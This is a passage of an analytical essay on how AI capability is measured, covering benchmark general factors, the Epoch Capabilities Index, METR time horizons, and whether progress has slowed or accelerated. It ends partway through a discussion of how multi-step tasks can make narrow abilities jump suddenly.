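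Their statistical test doesn't separate the two possibilities. A flexible curve fitted the data better than a straight line in the raw parameter count, but it would also do so if ability rose evenly with the logarithm of size. Their other figures are at least compatible with such a rise. The correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.62 when they used the models' ranks, which are the same for raw and log parameter counts, instead of the raw numbers. In an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues (2023), the largest of three factors correlated at 0.70 with the log of parameter count, according to Kearns (2025) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. That study had only 29 models, and its factor model fitted poorly.

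### What the plateau adds

The flat stretch between 10 and 20 billion parameters is harder to attribute to the axis. A log-linear trend would produce a gain of 0.3 units there, about 15% of the gain between 0.1 and 10 billion, but the smoothed curve showed roughly none. So the plateau is a real but small departure from that trend. If adding parameters had stopped helping at 10 billion, the curve should have stayed flat beyond 30 billion, but it didn't.

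A mixture of model families could produce a plateau like this without any family levelling off. Open models cluster at a few sizes. Meta's Llama 2, for example, comes in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the median model in the sample had 7.24 billion. On the even trend, going from 7 to 13 billion adds log₁₀(13/7), or about 0.27 units. Suppose many of the 7-billion models came from a newer family whose better training raised their scores by the same 0.27 units relative to an older family with 13-billion models. The two groups would then score the same, and a curve through the whole sample would be flat between them, even though each family improved steadily with size. Nobody has checked whether this happened, but it would require only a modest difference in training quality.

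Ilić and Gignac couldn't control for training quality because developers had not published details such as the amount of training text for enough of the models. They mention Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that parameters and text should grow together, and conclude that adding parameters will probably bring diminishing returns unless other characteristics, such as the number of training tokens, change to match. People who cite the paper as evidence that scaling is reaching its limits tend to leave out this condition.

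The sample is also less varied than its size of 591 models suggests, because many open models are fine-tunes of a developer's base model. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates by dropping models of the same size with very similar names, but two fine-tunes of the same base model with quite different names would both stay in. A fine-tune presumably inherits most of its general ability from its base model, so the sample may contain far fewer than 591 independent results, and the published margin of error for the correlation with size (0.48 to 0.59) is probably too narrow. Ilić and Gignac got similar results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, but those samples contained even more related models.

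Larger models had little room left to improve on HellaSwag, where the median score was 82%, or on Winogrande, where it was 79% and guessing gives 50%. The median on GSM8K was under 9%, so the test could hardly separate the weaker models. These ceilings probably explain some of the flattening, but not all of it, because the medians on the knowledge tests were between 54% and 59%.

### Steady gains within model families

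A better way to measure the return to size is to compare models that differ in size and little else. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 base models from 21 families. Each family contained models of several sizes trained in a similar way. They left out fine-tuned models, so each model came from a separate pretraining run. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability.

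The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, the third mainly to programming, and the three together accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues then worked out training compute for the models with public information and found that within each family

S ≈ θ · log(C) + ν,

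where S is the model's score on a component and C is its training compute. The slope θ is how much the family gains from each multiplication of compute, and ν is its head start. Both differ from family to family. For the first component, the straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family.

If all the models in a family are trained on the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, so the straight line also holds for the logarithm of model size. The table above shows this as an even trend.

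The result has three limitations. Ruan and colleagues note that developers typically release open models at only three to five sizes, and a straight line can fit three points well by chance. The component is built from percentage scores, which stop at 100, so it can't rise in a straight line forever. The models were open ones from 2024 or earlier, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Still, unlike the pooled curve, the within-family comparison controls for differences in training, so I expect it to be the better guide to the effect of size.

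Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict performance on harder tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they fitted the relationship between standard benchmarks and two suites of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal. The fit closely predicted GPT-4's results on the agent tasks. Programming ability mattered most. For these tasks, at least, a few broad dimensions contained most of the information needed for forecasting.

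### Whether the factor is only a measure of size

Larger models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark, and this alone could make the scores correlate. If you gave any two school tests to a mixed group of six-year-olds and adults, the results would correlate strongly because the adults would do better on both. Kearns argues in his Oxford master's thesis that the general factor in language models comes largely from differences in model size.

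Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on which earlier models scored below the average human. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.64. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the explained variance, and the logarithm of parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and each ability raises scores along an S-shaped curve. In that model, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. He concluded that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

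His own results give reasons to doubt this. When he used the S-shaped curve without size, the dominant factor broke up in nearly the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the change in how he converted scores to abilities caused most of the split, and that adding size made little difference. All three factors also rose with size, so they probably correlate with one another, which is another form a general factor can take. When he removed the effect of parameter count from each group of questions separately, the average correlation was still 0.48, down from 0.64. His model predicted unseen groups of questions slightly better on average than Ruan and colleagues' method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

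Krakauer made a similar check with release dates. Among 19 well-known models with results on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, leaving only how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations were still positive. So models of the same age differ on a general factor, just as models of the same size do. Better training data and methods are plausible causes, and parameter counts don't measure either.

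Kearns's three factors rose at different model sizes. The factor behind simple counting and parsing rose first, and the one behind sarcasm and everyday causal judgement rose later. The one behind puzzles with many steps to track appeared mostly in the largest models and had the steepest curve. An average of the three could therefore show diminishing returns while the last factor was only starting to rise.

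### Signs of specialisation

Krakauer found that the general factor weakened over time. He split the models into periods and repeated the analysis for each, using four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval for programming, and MATH for competition mathematics). The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% from April to September 2024, and 64% after that, when reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 arrived. He interprets this as specialisation, with all abilities rising together while every developer was scaling up in the same way, then starting to separate once some began training for reasoning.

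The 64% comes from only four models, and Krakauer says that the data are too few to confirm a second factor. Two unrelated tests taken by four models have an average squared correlation of one third by chance, so four unrelated tests would give a first component of between 50% and 71% on average. The 64% is therefore within the range expected with no general factor. By late 2024 the leading models were also bunched near the top of MMLU and GSM8K, where small differences in score are mostly noise. This noise lowers correlations even if one ability still drives performance on every test. When Krakauer pooled models from all periods, the first component never fell below 90%.

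He also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24, which he took as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But the method itself produces an average close to that. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and five quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlated with programming (0.53), which suggests two loose groups of abilities.

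In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed a larger sample of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A standard check on how many factors to keep indicated just one, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. They interpreted this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

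The general factor is weakest in the most varied set of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results, and it fills in missing scores with estimates from the most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave positive weight to everything from science questions to computer-aided design.

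| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, nine of them from MMLU | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | knowledge, reasoning, programming | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more results | a broad set from 2023 onwards | about 50% |

The differences in the table come at least as much from the choice of tests and models as from changes in the models themselves, so reading the column as a trend would be a mistake.

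Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant but easy to interpret. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weight to video, vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI calls this dimension "Claudiness" and links it to Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents.

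The post then describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers raise them all at once because customers want all of them. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

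In the deep world, a slowdown in the general factor would also slow hazardous abilities, as the reassuring argument assumes. In the contingent world, a developer could push one ability far ahead by training for it, with little effect on the aggregate, and an ability that nobody trained for could lag while the aggregate rose.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this when they adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. The combined result correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, as expected in the deep world. But one of the tests, the visual pattern puzzles known as Raven's matrices, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Neither number is precise with so few models, and the low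 one may partly reflect how badly many models read images. Still, the low correlation shows that a test can look quite unrelated to the general factor even when that factor accounts for three quarters of the variance on the usual benchmarks.

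## Capability indexes and whether the shape of their curve means anything

A general factor computed from one fixed set of tests stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Developers then move on to harder tests, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a competition mathematics exam, according to Epoch AI. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath. GSM8K was too easy to separate the two models, and FrontierMath would have been too hard for GPT-4.

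The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about forty benchmarks to place models on one scale. Diminishing returns, steady progress and acceleration are all claims about the shape of a curve on such a scale. The reassuring argument and the forecasts therefore both depend on whether that shape comes from the models' abilities or from how Epoch AI built the scale.

### How the index turns scores into one number

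The ECI uses an item response model, a tool from test theory that explains a score by the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the formula:

score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a benchmark's problems are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

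The function σ produces the S-shaped curve that causes the ceiling effect. The table shows a model's scores on an easy benchmark (D = 0) and a hard one (D = 4) as its capability rises one unit at a time, with α = 1 for both.

| Capability | Easy benchmark | Gain (points) | Hard benchmark | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 2% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 12% | 7 |
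| 3 | 95% | 7 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 50% | 23 |

Someone who looked only at the easy benchmark would see returns collapse, and someone who looked only at the hard one would see progress take off. Capability rose evenly the whole time. To recover it from a score p, Epoch AI in effect runs the formula backwards:

C = D + (1/α) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

The term ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of a correct answer. A score of 95% on the easy benchmark gives a capability C of 2.9, and 27% on the hard one gives 3.0, so the two tests produce nearly the same estimate. A chart of C against time has no ceiling as long as someone keeps adding benchmarks that the best models can't yet fully solve.

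Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together by minimising the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Models that took several tests put those tests on a common scale. Suppose a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one, both with α = 1. Its capability is then 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 4 units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark is 4 units above the old one, even if nobody gave it the old test. According to Epoch AI's FAQ on the index, overlapping results determine the difficulties and nobody sets them by hand.

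*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It also counts each benchmark once, however many questions it contains, so splitting a benchmark in half would double its influence. The fit is still decent on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the single capability number accounted for 81% of the variance in scores on average.

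The ECI fits specialised models less well. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny programming model, scored 35% on GSM8K, while Meta's LLaMA-13B, which has 26 times as many parameters, scored 21%. The ECI still rates the Alibaba model 16 points lower because it did badly on other tests.

The formula doesn't fix the units. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving every α. The paper therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the test of ambiguous sentences, to 0 and its α to 1. On that scale GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI chose rounder anchors. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, so

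ECI = 130 + 20 · (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

The two models were about 0.84 units apart on the old scale, so one old unit equals roughly 24 ECI points. Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with an ECI of 130.

### Uncertainty and the move to a Bayesian model

Epoch AI used to fit its index by finding a single best value for each parameter, and it estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry moved the index to a Bayesian model, which Epoch AI says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

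A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and gives more weight to those that make the observed scores likely. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside reconstruction that follows an earlier version by Barry, draws many complete sets of parameters this way instead of finding one best set. Under the old method, Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and Claude Opus 5 had 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7). These intervals overlap, so they don't show which model is better. With the Bayesian samples, one can count how often Fable 5 scores higher.

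The change of method leaves some ambiguity. In the outside reconstruction, four of ten sampling runs converged on a second solution, which shifted the projected dates for AI models to match various groups of people by a few months to several years.

Uncertainty grows at the top of a benchmark for a reason that the formula makes plain. A small error in a score p produces an error in capability of about

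error in C ≈ error in p / (α · p · (1 − p)).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score produces an error more than five times as large in the index. In the toy version of the index in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4. Combining benchmarks removes the flattening of the curve near a ceiling, but the index becomes less precise when a model's score on the hardest test is close to 100%.

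The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve, and according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

### The trend in the index since 2023

Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the ECI scores of models that had the highest ECI when they were released. For models that don't reason at length before answering, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the line rises by about 6 points a year. For reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, it rises by about 14 points a year.

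| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
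| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The lines differ in height as well as slope. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace. The data end on 1 September 2026 and don't include GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.5 Pro came out a little more than eight months after GPT-5 and scored almost 12 points higher, a somewhat faster rise than the trend of 14 points a year. If one accepts the scale, growth in general ability was not slowing during this period.

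By November the top two models were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI tested both and four others on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### The index against training compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also related capability to training compute. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, the paper assumes

C = k · ln(F) + b,

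where F is training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from more compute, and b captures how good the recipe is. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models had enough data. The estimates of k were 0.18 for the first, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. Ten times the compute then adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units, which is roughly 9 ECI points. This log-linear fit agrees with the straight lines that Ruan and colleagues found within families of open models.

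These numbers also give a rough split of the yearly trend between compute and better recipes. If leading developers increase compute fourfold a year, compute contributes 0.168 × ln(4), or 0.23 units. The paper attributes another 0.30 units a year to better recipes. The total of 0.53 is close to the observed 0.55, but this doesn't independently confirm the split, because the recipe term, b, is whatever compute leaves unexplained. On this estimate, if compute stopped growing and research continued as before, the index would still rise by about 7 points a year. The uncertainty is large, as the paper's range for the gain at fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or very roughly 2 to 12 points.

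Most of that uncertainty comes from k. The paper doesn't explain Llama 3.1's low value, but the public ECI figures suggest that the family's line may bend. The models share a recipe and data, so parameters stand in for compute. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the ECI from 115.4 to 125.5, about 11 points per tenfold increase. Going from 70 to 405 billion raised it only to 129.0, under 5 points per tenfold increase. The bend could easily be noise, since the interval for the smallest model alone runs from 104 to 121. If it is real, returns diminish even per tenfold increase in compute.

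### The same progress in points and in minutes

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress in time. It has skilled people do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR fits the curve

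P(success) = σ(α · (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time people need and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. This is the ECI formula again, with ln h in the place of capability and ln t in the place of difficulty.

Because every model attempts every task, the share of tasks a model completes almost determines its time horizon. In METR's data, the horizon doubles with roughly every 6-percentage-point increase in that share, so an 18-point increase makes it about eight times as long. The share of tasks completed has risen fairly linearly over time while the horizon has grown exponentially, although both come from the same successes and failures.

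Progress across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus looks different on the ECI than on METR's time horizons. The ECI values are from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, and the horizons are in minutes at 50% success.

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | less than 147 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 293 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 719 |

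The two steps are 5.5 and 5.0 ECI points, which looks steady or even slightly slowing. Measured in minutes, the time horizon grew by more than 146 and then by 426. The second step took ten weeks and was larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. On a log scale the apparent explosion disappears, because the first step was more than one doubling and the second was about 1.3.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found the link between the scales directly. It fitted

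h = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

in minutes, which accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. By this formula the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. So the 5.0 points between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 predict 1.1 doublings, not far from the 1.3 that METR measured.

Time-horizon measurements also have a ceiling problem. In a summary of METR's results, Globaia puts the longest horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks around that length, and tasks that take a skilled person several days are expensive to build and time.

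The result also depends on choices within METR's method. At 80% success instead of 50%, the time horizon rose only about 40% from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. One reanalysis found that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed lowered its 50% horizon by about a quarter. This happens because METR's formula fits a single slope to tasks of all lengths. Failures on short tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

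### Whether any scale measures the size of a step

On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Claims about diminishing returns or acceleration compare the sizes of gains, so they need an interval scale. Sceptics of capability indexes argue that no existing measure of AI provides one.

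In the ECI, the spacing comes from the link function, σ. The logistic curve is the conventional choice, but other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data about as well. The table below shows how much ability each step between the five scores on the easy benchmark above represents under the logistic link, a link based on the normal distribution, and one based on the Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails.

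| Step in score | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.66 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.1 |
| 95% to 98% | 1.00 | 0.43 | 11.0 |

Depending on the link function, the curve that relates ability to benchmark score, the same scores can show steady progress, a gradual slowdown or a runaway acceleration. This is less of a problem for the ECI, which can estimate a strong model's ability from a harder benchmark on which it scores near 50%, where the possible curves differ least. Sceptics accept that a different link function would mostly shift individual models without changing the broad picture. Models' ECI ranks correlate with their ECI scores at about 0.97.

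The more serious difficulty is that the ECI assumes every benchmark has the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Under that assumption, the fit can separate rapid improvement in models from benchmarks becoming easier to climb. Without it, the index could rise steadily while models slow down, if each new benchmark spreads the same scores over a smaller range of real ability. Statistical methods that drop the assumption, such as Mokken scaling, recover only the order of the models. The same problem arises in school testing. When psychologists join tests for different ages into one scale, some methods show children's progress speeding up through school and others show it slowing down, and little in the data favours one over the other.

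Stricter assumptions would give the scale real intervals. If all benchmarks had the same discrimination, a gain of one unit would multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7, on every question. When discrimination varies, the same gain multiplies the odds by 1.6 on a benchmark with α = 0.5 and by 7.4 on one with α = 2. Even if a set of benchmarks had equal discrimination, the scale would measure the odds of answering their questions correctly, and equal steps in those odds might not be equal steps in mathematical or programming ability. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but the scores don't show that the first student is 50% better.

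Time horizons are measured in human working time, which has a true zero and real multiples, but that time depends on who does the task and how hard they find it. A less able person takes roughly a constant factor longer than an abler one, and times rise exponentially as tasks get harder for the person attempting them. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its test-takers at tasks drawn from maintaining METR's code, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a certain kind of person. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, linear growth in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

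There is a case for taking minutes at face value, since employers pay for labour by the hour and an assistant that can carry out tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. The evidence for this is loose, though. As the horizon rose from about one hour to about five across 2025 and 2026, METR's studies found that software engineers using AI went from 20% slower to perhaps 20% faster, though the later figure has many caveats. Epoch AI's test of the two top ECI models on its own work points the same way.

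The objection convinces me that we shouldn't treat a step of 5 ECI points in 2026 as the same amount of ability as a step of 5 points in 2023, but it is a weaker argument against using the index at all. Mercury and alcohol thermometers once gave slightly different sizes for a degree, and physicists settled the matter by finding a scale on which many laws became simple. The ECI shows a little of the same simplicity. On one scale, the frontier since 2024 is nearly straight against time, several model families are nearly straight against the logarithm of compute, and the logarithm of the time horizon is nearly straight too. No one chose the scale to make all three straight. But the data are thin, and the benchmarks behind the ECI and METR's suite both lean towards tasks that a program can mark.

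### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The biggest claim based on the shape of the ECI curve is that progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reported that the rate of improvement nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. That analysis included models back to December 2021, but Epoch AI cautions that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* presented this finding alongside a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

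Sceptics say the index may have accelerated because its mix of benchmarks changed, even if no ability improved faster. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Suppose knowledge improves by 4 units a year and reasoning by 10, both at constant rates. An index that gives knowledge a weight of 0.7 and reasoning 0.3 rises by 5.8 units a year. If new tests reverse the weights, it rises by 8.2 units a year, an apparent acceleration of about 40%.

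Part of the acceleration may also come from how the ECI estimates discrimination (α), which is how steeply a benchmark's score rises with ability. The fit divides by α to convert score gains into ability gains, so underestimating α for newer benchmarks would overstate recent progress. In one reanalysis, benchmarks released since 2024 had about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about 2 times after removing the penalty that Epoch AI's fit places on extreme values. If the true ratio is 2, the fit credits newer models with a third too much progress. Dividing the 1.95-fold speed-up in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by 1.33 leaves about 1.5. This is a rough estimate, since the larger ratio is noisy and a full refit could come out differently, but it suggests that the penalty might account for part of the acceleration and probably not all of it.

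Epoch AI's most careful check is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index made from mathematics benchmarks, and one made from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, from a single straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, and tested how well each curve predicted the following months. A pair of straight lines best described three of the four measures, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. A single straight line did best on WeirdML.

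Ten small upgrades can look like faster progress than one large one, so Epoch AI checked whether the result depended on how often companies release models. It repeated the analysis with values interpolated for every day between releases, and the conclusions held.

Each cross-check has a sceptical reading, however:

- METR's suite is several sets of tasks joined end to end. Short software actions make up roughly the easiest quarter, and longer tasks most of the rest. The acceleration appears at about the point where the best models had finished the short tasks. As in the earlier example of a task with 100 steps, long tasks magnify small differences in reliability, so scores on them rise faster as ability grows. The bend could come from the join.
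- The mathematics index has only one component from before 2024, MATH Level 5, whose discrimination is 30 to 40% lower than that of the later ones. Its bend seems to be smaller than the ECI's, which fits the sceptical account, though by eye and not by any formal test.
- WeirdML is a single benchmark with no join and no change in its mixture of tasks, and it shows no bend. Epoch AI's explanation is that models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted. It also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a real bend could have gone unnoticed.

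The timing of the acceleration is also uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster METR trend to February or March 2024, more than six months before o1-preview, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster line. Epoch AI dated the change in the same series to October 2024. Because the two fits disagree by seven or eight months, the date is weak evidence about the cause. The method used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also reported accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, and the 1.95-fold change in the real data fell just short of the paper's twofold threshold for detection.

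A fixed test avoids the problem of a changing mixture, and Epoch AI has scored models on one, OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4 scored 1% in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% in June 2024. Three months later o1-mini scored 47%, and GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025. In log-odds, scores rose by about 1.6 a year up to June 2024, by 2.5 over the next three months, and by about 2.7 a year after that. The first rate is uncertain because a rounded score of 1% could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. Still, the scores follow the pattern Epoch AI found, a jump followed by a faster climb than before.

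I think the acceleration in competition mathematics is real, and the one in programming probably is too, but this doesn't settle whether general ability accelerated. Sceptics argue that the index came to put more weight on the skills that were improving fastest, and we can't refute that with a test of competition mathematics. Epoch AI makes a related concession when it warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check automatically. The 14 points a year are best taken as the pace of improvement on the sort of task that developers train for.

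### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

If sceptics are right that the data determine only the order of models, the safe conclusions are those that stay true when the scale is stretched or squeezed without changing that order. More conclusions meet this condition than one might expect.

Rescaling an index in a way that preserves the order of scores doesn't change how models rank. GPT-5 is above GPT-4.5 on any such scale, although it very likely used less training compute. The best score has also kept rising on any such scale, which rules out a plateau in the strict sense of no improvement at all.

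Comparisons of the time or compute needed to reach the same level also stay valid when the scale is stretched, because they only require deciding when two models are equally good. In May 2024 DeepSeek-V2 had an ECI of 124.6, slightly above the 121.9 of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with roughly a twentieth of the training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 had about the same ECI (157.3) as OpenAI's best models of February and March (156.2 and 158.6), which puts it four or five months behind. Errors in the scores can still change either result.

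For the same reason, the date on which models pass a given level does not depend on the scale. If evaluators decide that a hazardous capability requires at least the general ability of some reference model, the first model to overtake it does so on the same day whether ability is measured in ECI points, minutes or ranks. They cannot tell from the index whether the remaining distance to a higher level is small or large.

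Whether a capability curve is flattening depends on the scale used, because a change of scale can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line, a flattening curve or an accelerating one. This affects the first premise of the reassuring argument, that each further unit of compute adds less than the one before. On the ECI, capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so the gain per operation falls steeply. But the time horizon is exponential in capability, so it grows as a power of compute. With the paper's estimates, the exponent is 3.69 × 0.168, or about 0.62, and ten times the compute gives a horizon about four times as long. If the exponent were above 1, returns to compute would diminish in ECI points but increase in minutes for the same models. The second premise, that a smaller rise in the aggregate means a smaller rise in general ability, is weaker still, because it requires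 the sizes of steps on the index to be meaningful.

Extrapolated dates also depend on the scale used, since a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes, 426 more than its predecessor from 73 days earlier. If the horizon kept growing by 426 minutes every 73 days, it would take about 123 days to double. If it kept growing by the same factor every 73 days, it would take about 56 days.

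## How a smooth average can hide sudden changes in single abilities

An index like the ECI can rise evenly, or flatten, while one of the abilities it measures goes from useless to reliable within a few months. This contradicts the third premise of the reassuring argument, that dangerous abilities rise in step with general ability and so slow down when it does.

### Tests that cover a narrow range of ability

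Under the ECI formula, a score rises from 10% to 90% when ability increases by 2 · ln(9) / α units, or about 4.4/α, where α is the test's discrimination. At the recent pace of 0.55 units a year, the best models would take eight years to do this on a test with α = 1 and one year on a test with α = 8. On the second test, their annual scores could be 1%, 50% and 99%, while the index rose by the same 0.55 units each year.

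A test may have a high α because its questions all depend on the same skill. A broad exam mixes easy and hard questions, so its scores rise gradually. A narrow hazardous ability, such as exploiting one kind of software flaw, may be more like the single-skill test.

### Tasks with many steps in a row

Some harmful tasks succeed only if every step in a long series goes right. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tests models on a 32-step cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all 32 with probability p³².

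| Success per step | Gain (points) | Success on all 32 steps | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | | 0.1% | |
| 90% | 10 | 3% | 3 |
| 95% | 5 | 19% | 16 |
| 99% | 4 | 72% | 53 |

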